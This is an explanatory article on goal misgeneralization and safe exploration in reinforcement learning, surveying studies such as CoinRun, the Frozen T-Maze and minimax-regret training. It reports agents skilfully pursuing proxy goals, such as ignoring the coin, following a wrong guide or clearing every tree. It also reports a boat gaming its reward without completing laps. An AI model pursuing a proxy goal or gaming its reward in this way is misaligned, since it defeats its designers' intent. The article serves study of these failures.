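# Safe exploration and the correction of wrongly learned goals in reinforcement learning

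## Proxy goals, exploration and the conflict between them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right move. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Engineers have used the method to master Go, control robots and decide what people see on social media.

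Reinforcement learning creates at least two safety problems. One is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward signal because the wrong goal and the right one called for the same behaviour throughout training. The other is that a system can do damage while it is still learning what its actions lead to, and the effort to prevent this is called safe exploration. Researchers mostly study the two problems separately, but preventing damage can make a wrong goal harder to detect, because safety rules may keep the system out of the situations that would reveal it.

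### How a reinforcement learner learns

The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps its observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. Many tasks are divided into episodes. An episode ends when the agent succeeds, dies or runs out of time, and then the environment resets.

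Reward comes step by step, but training aims at the return, which adds up the rewards of a whole episode. Most methods also shrink each later reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so faster routes score slightly higher.

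A reinforcement learning agent has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that look worse in order to learn about them. If it always took the action with the best record so far, it would never discover a better one. The simplest method, ε-greedy, takes the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and a random one otherwise. Boltzmann exploration also chooses at random, but gives higher probability to actions that look better. A third method adds a bonus to the reward for actions the agent has rarely tried in a given state and, like the other two, takes no account of danger.

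Methods also differ in whose experience they can use. On-policy methods, such as the popular proximal policy optimization (PPO), learn only from what the current policy does. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state, can also use data from older policies, other agents or human demonstrators. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a toy example of how much this can matter. An agent on its way to gold worth 50 can stop for whisky worth 5, but the whisky makes most of its later moves random. Q-learning rates each action as if the best policy followed it. That policy walks straight to the gold, so Q-learning ignores the random moves and counts the whisky as 5 extra points. An on-policy learner trains on the random moves and learns to avoid the whisky. Off-policy learning can draw on more experience, but it still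 has no data on situations that none of its sources encountered.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible spot, it got through the levels as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

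The reward was correct in every level, since the agent received it for getting the coin and for nothing else. But in training, an agent that simply went right received exactly the same reward as one that tried to get the coin. The intended goal is the reward function that the designers want the agent to pursue, here getting the coin. A proxy goal, here going right, is a different reward function that leads to nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in some other situations. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct.

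A policy that ignored coins would still reach some of them by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. The trained agent missed it somewhat less often than that, which suggests that the coin still had a slight effect on its behaviour. They also tested which proxy the agent had learned, since "go right" and "go to the wall" were just as hard to tell apart in training. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 runs in which it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future return, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies in the same training run.

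*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the same agent failing through incompetence in one test and through pursuing the wrong goal in another. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. During training, an expert bot visited them in the correct order, so following the bot earned reward. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully round the obstacles and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its past rewards. Its competence made the outcome worse than standing still or moving at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

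Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for whether a failing agent has a wrong goal or no goal. The test compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were aiming at a reward with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule that aims at nothing. The failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the test reward is low and the path is more probable under the first explanation. On constructed paths in a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. The computation becomes intractable in large environments, so in CoinRun they judge the agent by observing its behavior. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be able to pursue the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do so. Otherwise they count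 the failure as one of ability.

The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Ngo and colleagues argue this in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) for an agent that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. Improving the world model should reduce incompetence, but if the reward model is skewed, it also makes the agent better at planning towards the wrong goal. Although this argument is theoretical, it is consistent with the spheres example.

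A wrongly written reward is a different fault. In one of the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, the designers want a boat to complete laps, and it earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Stepping back and forth over a single arrow earns as much as sailing round the track, so the boat can score highly without completing a lap. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scores badly on the reward that trained it. Scoring the agent's behaviour in the new situation with the training reward therefore helps distinguish the two faults, since a high score suggests a wrongly written reward and a low score suggests bad generalization. Bengio and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that both faults can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly from it. But where the reward is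 already correct, as in CoinRun, rewriting it does not fix the problem.

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for this failure. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in a new setting. Without that variety, the agent tends to memorize sequences of moves and can no longer act competently when the setting changes. Second, there must be a proxy that goes along with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. An agent that meets both conditions might still learn the intended goal, depending on its inductive bias, which is its built-in leaning towards some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn the proxy when it rests on simpler features or yields reward more often than the intended goal. The first condition is troubling because it is also what makes an agent useful. Variety alone does not prevent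 the failure either, as the 100,000 levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define precisely when a proxy goal diverges from the intended goal. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Such levels never give a training signal against optimal pursuit of the proxy, however many of them the agent plays. A level is distinguishing, by a margin C, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best achievable intended return by more than C. They write α for the share of distinguishing levels in training and β for the share in deployment, and the worrying case is when α is near zero and β is near one.

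The analysis assumes that developers can train in distinguishing levels once they have found them, and that the reward there is reliable. The first assumption is easy to meet in a simulator, but on a real road or a hospital ward, somebody has to permit the training.

### What safe exploration asks for

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) explains why an agent might not be allowed to explore. Exploring means taking actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well. In a video game the worst outcome is a lost life, but a robot helicopter can fly into the ground, and a cleaning robot trying out ways to mop might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Designers can hard-code a rule against each disaster if the disasters are few and known in advance, but they could never list every disaster for an agent that runs a power grid.

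Safe exploration means gathering experience while keeping harm during learning below a set limit. In the island task of Leike and colleagues, a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island, with a running measure of its distance from the water. A robot that drowns a few hundred times in training has failed, even if it then learns to reach the goal dry. Training in simulators avoids much of this harm, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected training to move into the real world because people and complex systems are difficult to simulate.

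*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) divides the field's models into those that add a constraint separate from the reward and those that keep reward as the only objective and count harm as part of it.

The constraint version has become the prevalent one, according to Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. The environment emits a second number at each step, a cost, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the policy π that solves

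maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected total cost and d is the cost limit. Because the limit applies to an expectation, single violations can still happen. A stricter variant requires safety at every step, and designers often enforce it with an outside mechanism such as a shield, which blocks an action that it judges too risky before the agent carries it out.

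Designers can include harm in the reward by subtracting a penalty for each accident. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay well enough, the car does best by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designers instead pick an acceptable collision rate and raise the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues add that no formula gives the right fine for a desired level of safety before training starts. Too small a fine leaves the agent dangerous, and too large a one may stop it from learning anything. Even a fine that produces a safe final policy does not guarantee safety during training.

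A single objective can still represent a disaster that no later success makes up for, by letting reward fall without limit. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can either abstain, which always earns 0, or act, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They prove that for some distributions of situations, an agent that always acts on its first turn has an infinite expected loss. They also describe the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two untried actions is boundlessly good, the other is boundlessly bad, and no learner can do better than guess. Any guarantee of safe learning therefore depends on something known beforehand, such as a safe fallback or a resemblance between new situations and familiar ones.

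The two versions are closely related mathematically. Kushwaha and colleagues show that a common way to solve the constrained problem is to maximize r − λc, where r is the reward, c is the cost and λ is the penalty per unit of cost. The algorithm raises λ when the cost exceeds d and lowers it when the cost is below d. The designer therefore sets the limit, and the algorithm searches for the penalty that keeps the cost within it. Critics of constraints object, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, that someone still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong.

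When an agent has learned the wrong goal, a more important gap is that both objectives, in their standard form, score a policy by the reward and harm it produces in the training environment. Neither counts the value of learning something about the goal that would help only after deployment.

### The corridor example

The evidence for the two problems comes from separate experiments. Langosco and colleagues set no limit on harm in CoinRun. The Safety Gym benchmark of Ray and colleagues records the final policy's performance, its compliance with the cost limit and the average cost over training, but it doesn't measure whether the agent learned a proxy goal. The conflict between the two problems is therefore an inference, which a small invented example makes easier to examine.

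An agent runs along a corridor to find a coin. The coin is worth 1 and nothing else pays. In 97 of every 100 training levels the coin lies at the far end. In the other 3 it lies in a side passage beside a drop, and entering the passage carries a 1% chance of a fall, which ends the episode without the coin. In deployment a fence closes off the drop, and half of the coins lie in side passages. Compare a policy that learned "go to the end" with one that learned "go to the coin":

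| Policy | Coins per 100 training levels | Falls per 10,000 training levels | Coins per 100 deployment levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the end | 97 | 0 | 50 |
| Go to the coin | 99.97 | 3 | 100 |

In the notation of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, α is 0.03 and β is 0.5. Regret is the gap between the return of the best available policy and the return actually earned. For the end-seeking policy, it is about 0.03 per level in training and 0.5 in deployment. Anyone who looked only at training would see an agent that collects 97% of the coins, never falls, and even has the better safety record.

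A small share of distinguishing levels can be enough to correct a proxy, but only if the agent explores them. If it runs to the end in one of the 3 levels, it finds nothing there, which is some evidence that reaching the end is not always rewarded. To learn what is rewarded, it has to enter the side passage. At a 1% risk of falling per trip, 100 trips lead to one fall on average, and the agent needs about 3,300 training levels to come across that many side passages.

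Suppose a safety rule limits the expected number of falls per level. The coin-seeking policy averages 0.0003 falls per level, so a limit at or above that figure doesn't affect it. A limit of 0.0001 lets the agent enter a third of the side passages, and a limit of zero lets it enter none. If the designers instead put a penalty of F into the reward for each fall, entering a passage is worth 0.99 − 0.01F, which is positive only while F is below 99. Above 99, the best policy in training leaves those coins where they are. By the definition above, the 3 levels are then no longer distinguishing, because "go to the end" is optimal in every training level. A heavy penalty therefore makes the proxy correct throughout training, but the agent still loses half of the coins once the fence is up.

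How bad this is depends on whether the side passages are actually dangerous during training and whether anything keeps the agent out of them. If the fence is already there during training and no rule bars the agent from entering, there is no conflict. The agent can enter any number of times without falling, and correcting its goal only requires enough of the right experience.

Suppose instead that the fence is there but a shield still blocks every side passage, perhaps because its designers tuned it on levels with an open drop. The agent then keeps its proxy goal, and the shield makes nobody safer. A more accurate estimate of the risk would let the agent enter the side passages and safely find the evidence against its proxy.

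If the drop is open and the 1% risk is genuine, the conflict is real. Refining the risk estimate does not help, because the estimate is already right. The designers can accept some falls, look for evidence outside the agent's own experience, or deploy a policy whose goal they have not tested. It would help to know whether there is a fence, but a cautious agent may never find out. Liaw and Plaut note that abstaining gives no information about what acting would have brought, so an agent that never enters the passage collects the same data whether or not there is a fence.

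## How an agent's own behaviour keeps contradicting evidence away

A safety rule can keep the corridor agent out of the side passages, but ordinary training can do the same without a rule. An agent that learns from its own behaviour sees less of its environment as that behaviour settles, and it may stop seeing the situations that would have corrected it.

### How learning narrows experience

Early in training, a policy acts almost at random, so its experience is varied. An on-policy method such as PPO collects a batch of episodes with the current policy, makes the actions that turned out well more likely, discards the batch, and collects the next one with the updated policy. Successful actions therefore fill more of each new batch. After many rounds, the policy does nearly the same thing in every episode.

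The training loss is an average over the batch. A situation that no longer occurs adds nothing to that average, so the loss is the same whether the network would handle it well or badly. If some feature of the observations matters only in such situations, the network can stop using it without losing reward.

In the corridor example, the correcting signal fades quickly. Let p be the probability that the agent turns into a side passage with a coin in it. Turning in earns 0.99 on average and running on earns 0. If a single parameter sets p through the logistic function, a common way to turn a score into a probability, then the average push on that parameter towards turning in is

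0.03 × 0.99 × p(1 − p)

where 0.03 is the share of levels with a coin in a side passage. At p = 0.5 the push is about 0.0074. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.00003, some 250 times weaker. Turning in pays as well as it ever did, but the agent so rarely does it that the payoff hardly appears in the data.

The other 97 levels can drive p down. Turning aside there only delays reaching the coin, and because the network uses the same parameters in every level, what it learns in the 97 can carry over to the 3. The agent still earns 0 whenever it runs past a coin in a side passage. But if it runs past the coin every time, the returns don't show which action would have been better, and once the critic predicts 0 for such levels, those returns stop changing the policy.

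### The Frozen T-Maze

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) study a closely related effect they call policy confounding. The agent's own regular behaviour creates a false correlation between what it observes and what earns reward, and the network comes to rely on it.

The main example is a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. At the start the agent sees a green or a purple signal, and it then has to cross the maze to the goal of the same colour. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the right goal, -1 for the wrong one, and -0.1 for every step. The agent always observes its location but sees the signal only at the start. Once it has settled on one short route for green and a separate one for purple, it no longer needs to remember the signal as it crosses, because if it is on the green route, the signal must have been green. A policy that looks only at location then earns full reward.

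To test whether agents fall into this habit, Suau and colleagues trained them with PPO in the ordinary maze and evaluated them in one with a patch of ice in the middle, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower routes. After slipping, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal, even though the task had not changed and they could have switched routes at any time during training.

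Suau and colleagues call a representation of the state Markov if it is enough to predict the reward and what follows after any action, however the agent reached that state. In the maze, the smallest such representation consists of the signal and the current location. Under the trained policy, location alone gives correct predictions in every state the policy visits. They prove that whenever only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation are enough for correct predictions in the states a policy visits, the policy confounds the reduced representation.

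The paper defines confounding with the do-operator, notation from causal inference that distinguishes observing a fact from bringing it about. An onlooker who sees the trained agent arrive at the green goal can infer that the signal was green and that the reward will be +1. If someone instead places the agent at the green goal, the signal could have been either colour, and the reward could be +1 or −1. This difference does not show up as long as the agent follows its policy's usual routes.

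Suau and colleagues also swapped the signal in the agent's memory and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a strong effect in the top right of the maze, near a goal. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared and the signal mattered only at the start. The network had learned to use the signal near the goal, then lost that ability while its training performance was still fine. A lookup table with a separate entry for each state would have kept it, because entries for states the agent stops visiting don't change.

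### What kept the agents flexible

The full set of experiments compares PPO with DQN, an off-policy method that does Q-learning with a neural network. DQN stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it. Both methods ran with 10 random seeds in three grid worlds, each with a test version that forces the agent off its usual path.

| Grid world | What a settled agent can ignore | What changes in the test | Did random actions preserve test performance? |
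|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The colour of the signal | Ice pushes the agent onto the other route | Yes |
| Key2Door | Whether it has picked up the key | The agent starts near the door, without the key | No |
| Diversion | Which row it is in | A sign forces it into the bottom row | Yes |

In all three, PPO's test performance rose along with its training performance and then fell once the agent committed to one path. DQN stayed optimal in both versions long after it converged, because its replay buffer still held experience from many earlier policies.

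That protection depends on the size of the buffer. A standard buffer discards the oldest experience first, and when Suau and colleagues cut its size from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, DQN's test performance also declined. By the same logic, a larger buffer would only postpone the problem, since a long enough training run would fill it with uniform recent experience.

The other remedy was to keep some of the agent's actions random. DQN's exploration rate normally fell from 1 to 0 over the first 20,000 steps. When it stopped falling at 0.1, DQN did well in the altered T-Maze even with the small buffer. PPO's test performance no longer declined when 20% of its actions were replaced with random ones. Random actions also helped in Diversion, but they were not enough in Key2Door.

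Suau and colleagues built these grid worlds to demonstrate the effect, and they leave open how common it is in realistic settings. They do cite earlier reports of similar behaviour in larger environments, including game-playing agents that picked up cues from the on-screen timer or background clouds.

### From habits to goals

These experiments tested whether a policy still chose correctly off its usual path and whether the network still used the relevant information, but none of them measured a goal.

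The narrowing argument still applies to goals. If two goals lead to the same actions in every situation the current policy visits, on-policy data cannot distinguish them. Habits and goals are also hard to distinguish in practice. A policy that walks to the goal's old location counts as goal-directed under the formal test of Langosco and colleagues, although "walk to that square" could just as well describe a habit. Suau and colleagues imagine an office robot that fetches coffee by a direct corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy. To an observer, the robot's competence at the wrong job looks much like the pursuit of a proxy goal.

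The remedies are less certain to transfer to wrongly learned goals. A large replay buffer helped DQN keep using information it had already learned to use. An agent with a proxy goal may never have learned the intended goal, in which case old experience helps only if it includes situations where the two goals call for different behaviour.

Whether exploration can help also depends on where the correlation comes from. In CoinRun, the designers put the coin at the end of every training level, so no exploration could have separated the coin from the end wall. In the T-Maze, routes that would have contradicted the correlation were always open, but the agent stopped taking them. The corridor example is like the T-Maze, so how its agent explores matters.

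### Why random actions seldom lead far

If an ε-greedy agent has exploration rate e and A possible actions, each particular random action comes up with probability e/A. Suppose that a deviation takes k particular actions in a row, and that the policy would choose something else each time. The probability of the whole sequence is then about

(e/A)^k

With e = 0.1 and four actions, the agent has a 1 in 40 chance of taking a given step off the path. The chance falls to 1 in 1,600 for two given steps in a row and to about 1 in 100 million for five. Doubling e to 0.2 raises the chance of five steps only to 1 in 3.2 million, and the agent then wastes twice as many actions everywhere else.

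Suppose the coin in the corridor example lies five steps into its side passage, and the agent's policy is to turn back at each of those steps. With e = 0.1, four actions, and a coin there in only 3 levels out of 100, the agent will reach the coin by chance about once in 3.4 billion training levels. An agent that entered on purpose would get one about once in 34 levels. The first figure is so extreme because the policy turns back at every step. If it carried on inwards after one accidental turn, the agent would need only one random action to reach the coin.

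This arithmetic probably explains why noise helped in two of the grid worlds but failed in Key2Door. The Diversion agent can enter the other row in one step, and the T-Maze agent can switch routes in two. In Key2Door, an agent has to walk away from the key for most of the corridor to reach the door without it.

Figures from a later version of Key2Door allow a rough check. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, lets the agent move only left or right and starts it four steps from the last cell before the door, with the key in the other direction. He estimated how often an agent in that last cell would lack the key, for policies that choose the best action with different probabilities:

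| Probability of the best action | Chance of four wrong steps in a row | Estimated share of visits without the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.168 |
| 0.6 | 0.026 | 0.069 |
| 0.7 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.000 |

The estimates are somewhat higher than the simple formula predicts, presumably because an agent can also get there by wandering back and forth, but they fall just as steeply. With two actions, a policy that picks the right action 90% of the time acts at random 20% of the time. Even with that much noise, the agent almost never experiences the one situation where the key makes a difference.

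### Giving rare experience more weight

When contradicting experience is rare but not absent, a learner can give it more influence. Suau argues that a standard tool already does this. Many on-policy methods update the policy with the advantage, A = Q − V, where Q is the return that follows from an action in a state and V is the critic's estimate of the average return from there. Engineers subtract V to make the updates less noisy. Suau proves that when the policy cannot tell certain states apart, the advantage equals

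A = (1 − P)(Q − Q̃)

P is the probability of this particular state and action among all those the policy cannot distinguish, and Q̃ is the average return of the others. As a case becomes more common, 1 − P approaches zero and each new example of it changes the policy less.

For a Key2Door agent that looks only at its location, the advantage of moving right with the key shrinks from 0.305 to 0.006 as its probability of choosing the best action rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The advantage of moving right without the key falls from −0.695 to −0.994. The raw returns stay at 1 with the key and 0 without it, so if the agent trains on them, each routine success keeps strengthening its habit of moving right as much as before.

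Suau trained some agents with advantages and others with raw returns in the same three grid worlds. The agents that used advantages did well in the training and test versions, but those that used raw returns did poorly in the test versions.

The PPO agents in the earlier experiments also used advantages, but they failed. Suau's explanation is that most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which cancels the damping. When he switched the rescaling on in Key2Door, the agents failed the test again. The rescaling, a default setting that few users think about, may therefore affect whether an agent keeps a wrongly learned behaviour.

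Subtracting V leaves the average update unchanged, so the method's benefit comes from how the agent learns from limited samples. With larger batches, agents trained on raw returns also improved in Key2Door and Diversion, but barely in the T-Maze. Extra weight also can't help with a situation that never enters a batch, and this limit matters for learned goals. Suau says that using the advantage doesn't guarantee a correct representation, and he draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

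### Starting episodes somewhere else

An agent can reach distant situations more reliably if it explores for many steps in a row. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) adds a phase of pure exploration to the start of each training episode. For a random number of steps, up to a maximum K, the agent ignores reward and tries to reach new states. It then treats the state it has reached as the start of the episode and pursues reward as usual. The agent trains only on this second part, so the method also works with on-policy learners such as PPO.

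Their first test used a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre and four training tasks. Each task had its own starting arm and background colour, so along the best paths the colour perfectly predicted the right move. Ordinary PPO solved all four tasks but did not reliably reach the goal against a new background. When each episode began with up to 8 random steps, the agent met every colour in every arm, so colour no longer predicted the right move. This agent learned more slowly than ordinary PPO but ended with similar training performance, and over 100 seeds it did significantly better on the new background. No training task contained that background, so the exploration helped indirectly, by breaking a false correlation.

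On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, Weltevrede and colleagues trained on 200 levels of each game with K = 200. They saw no significant difference in 11 games, a possible improvement in 3 and a possible decline in 2. They suspect that their exploring agent did not get far enough to find usefully different starting points.

A follow-up paper by Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, reports clearer gains. In Four Rooms, a grid world where the agent must reach a goal through doorways, agents trained on 200 layouts and were tested on 200 others with new doorway arrangements. The exploration phase improved test performance for both DQN and PPO over 20 seeds, even though PPO did worse in training. It also helped in a first-person maze based on the video game Doom, where agents trained with 4 goal positions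 and faced 14 in the test. In two simulated robot-control tasks, the gain was slight and statistically doubtful when the agent received exact measurements, but clearer in at least one of the tasks when it received images.

The paper also found that more exploration is not enough by itself. DQN agents that explored heavily throughout training covered more of Four Rooms than agents with a separate exploration phase, but they generalized worse. Their estimates of future return were less accurate, because an agent that keeps making exploratory moves seldom sees the return its own policy would have earned from the same state. This suggests that an agent with a proxy goal needs to follow its policy in situations where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour, and observe the resulting reward, rather than just pass through them.

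In nearly all of these tasks, the agent has to reach a target state, and none of them measured harm during training. An exploration phase that ignores reward also ignores any penalty in the reward, so in the corridor example the agent would go past the open drop as readily as past the fence. Designers who control a simulator can instead choose training levels to expose an agent's weaknesses.

### When the proxy destroys the resource

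Since all of these agents eventually stop training, it is natural to ask whether one that never stopped would correct itself as soon as its proxy began to fail. Shah and colleagues tested a case of this in an environment they call the Tree Gridworld. An agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid with 10 trees and earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. The environment never resets, and the agent goes on learning for as long as it acts. Whenever there are fewer than 10 trees, a new one appears at each step with probability

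r = max(r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

where n is the number of trees left and r_min is one in a million. With 5 trees standing, a new one appears about every 4 or 5 steps. With 1 tree it takes about 12 steps, and with none it takes a million steps on average. The best policy is therefore to chop less when trees are scarce.

At first the agent was so clumsy that the grid stayed full of trees. Getting better at chopping always raised its reward, so nothing it experienced distinguished "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible". Then it became good enough to chop faster than the trees grew back. It cleared most of the 256 copies of the grid it trained on and earned almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone, the trees recovered, and it settled into chopping mainly when 7 or more were standing.

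Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization because the agent's behaviour at its peak fits the goal of chopping quickly, which had earned it good reward until then. One could instead call it a failure of foresight, since a simple learner cannot know what happens to a bare grid before it has seen one. On either reading, the agent received the feedback that could separate the two policies only after it had become skilled enough to do the damage.

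The recovery also depended on trees growing back. With r_min at one in a million and 256 bare grids, a tree appears in one of them about every 3,900 steps, which gives the agent a little to learn from. When Shah and colleagues set r_min to zero, the agent again cut down every tree, and none grew back. Further training could not teach it restraint because there were no trees left to cut.

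## How much contradicting experience it takes to correct a proxy

An agent can keep a proxy goal despite meeting situations that contradict it, if those situations are too rare to affect its training much. How many it needs to correct the proxy depends heavily on how training selects levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this with two theorems and a set of experiments.

### How a small shortfall in training hides a large one

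As before, α and β are the shares of distinguishing levels in training and in deployment, and C is the margin by which the proxy can fall short in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Real training stops before reaching the optimum, so they model it as finding some policy whose average return is within an optimisation error ε of the best.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. If α is no larger than ε, at least one nearly optimal policy fully pursues the proxy. In deployment, that policy falls short of the best intended return by more than βC.

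The proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level and loses more than C in each distinguishing level. This policy earns the full intended return in non-distinguishing levels. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, and these levels make up a share α of training, so its average training loss is at most α, which is within the allowed error. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

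In the corridor example, with α at 0.03 and β at 0.5, "go to the end" scores an average of 0.03 below the optimum per training level, ignoring the risk of a fall. It therefore counts as nearly optimal whenever the optimisation error is at least 0.03, but it misses half of the coins in deployment.

More precise training rules out this policy but not milder versions of it. An optimisation error of 0.01 still allows a policy that ignores one in three side-passage coins. In deployment, where half of the coins lie in side passages, that policy misses a sixth of all coins. Any shortfall confined to distinguishing levels is β/α times larger in deployment than in training, or about 17 times larger here.

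The theorem proves only that a proxy-pursuing policy is among the acceptable ones. The acceptable policy that training produces depends on inductive bias, which the theory leaves out. The theorem also doesn't give a usable threshold, because no one can determine ε from a training run, so the threshold has to come from experiments.

### Measured thresholds

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents and varied the percentage of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly instead of at the end. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and higher percentages improved it further. With their usual 100,000 training levels, 2% is 2,000 levels.

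Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a 13 × 13 maze. They varied α, the share of distinguishing levels, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and added runs with none of these levels and runs with only these levels. The ordinary training method was domain randomization, which draws a fresh batch of levels from a fixed distribution for every PPO update.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of contradicting levels at which ordinary training learned the intended goal |
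|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Get the coin | Go right | Largely at 2%, the lowest share above zero |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the grid-world agents still did well in non-distinguishing levels, and in the others they capably pursued the proxy.

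The agents in Cheese in the Corner trained for 200 million steps, in episodes of at most 128 steps, so each agent played at least 1.5 million episodes. If α, the share of levels with the cheese in a random place, is 10%, at least 150,000 of those episodes contradict the proxy. Even with α at 1%, an agent played more than 15,000 such levels and still did not reliably learn to go to the cheese. The share of contradicting levels seems to matter more than their number.

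Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.1%, the agents gradually dropped the proxy when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower values of α, the gains tapered off, even after 1.5 billion steps.

The threshold also depends on how prominent the proxy is in what the agent observes. The agent's input is a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. In the main experiments, six grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn. When a single grid marked the dish, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small values of α. The 1% figure therefore depends partly on how the researchers encoded the dish.

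Experiences also differ in how strongly they contradict a proxy. In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and varied the region's size. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner loses little reward when the cheese is nearby, so each of those levels is weak evidence against the proxy.

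### What the agent learned first

A share such as 2% also doesn't show when the agent gets the contradicting experience. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a small maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards, Brown and Young offered each agent pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first.

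Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second object did not have. When the two objects shared a feature, such as their shape, the agents came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new one. Brown and Young reproduce this with a simple model. Let v be the value the agent places on the object it is training to reach. Each update to v is then proportional to

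(1 − τv) × σ(v) × (1 − σ(v))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(v) is the probability of reaching the object, and τ is a small constant. As v grows, the update shrinks towards zero. If an old preference for crosses already takes the agent to a red cross, there is little left to teach it about red. By the same reasoning, an agent that has already learned "go to the end" gains little from learning about coins in the 97 corridor levels where the coin lies at the end.

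Brown and Young trained each agent only once, in toy mazes. A version of their model that ignored the order of the stages predicted preferences almost as well, so order seems to explain a fairly small part of the variation.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a related result for small language models in a puzzle environment. Whether reinforcement learning made a model resistant to correction depended on how often the right action succeeded before that training began, and on how much experience of its success the training provided. If the same holds for Cheese in the Corner, the count of 15,000 levels overstates how much corrective experience the mouse got, because a level in which it walks to the corner and never finds the cheese gives it no success to learn from.

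### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Ordinary training gives little weight to levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, because those levels are rare. Minimax expected regret removes this dependence on rarity. An adversary, a program that selects levels, responds to each policy with the levels where the policy's regret is highest. Training looks for the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest.

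The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible. They prove that the policy's intended return in deployment is within ε of the best, for any mix of the same levels. The share α does not appear in this guarantee.

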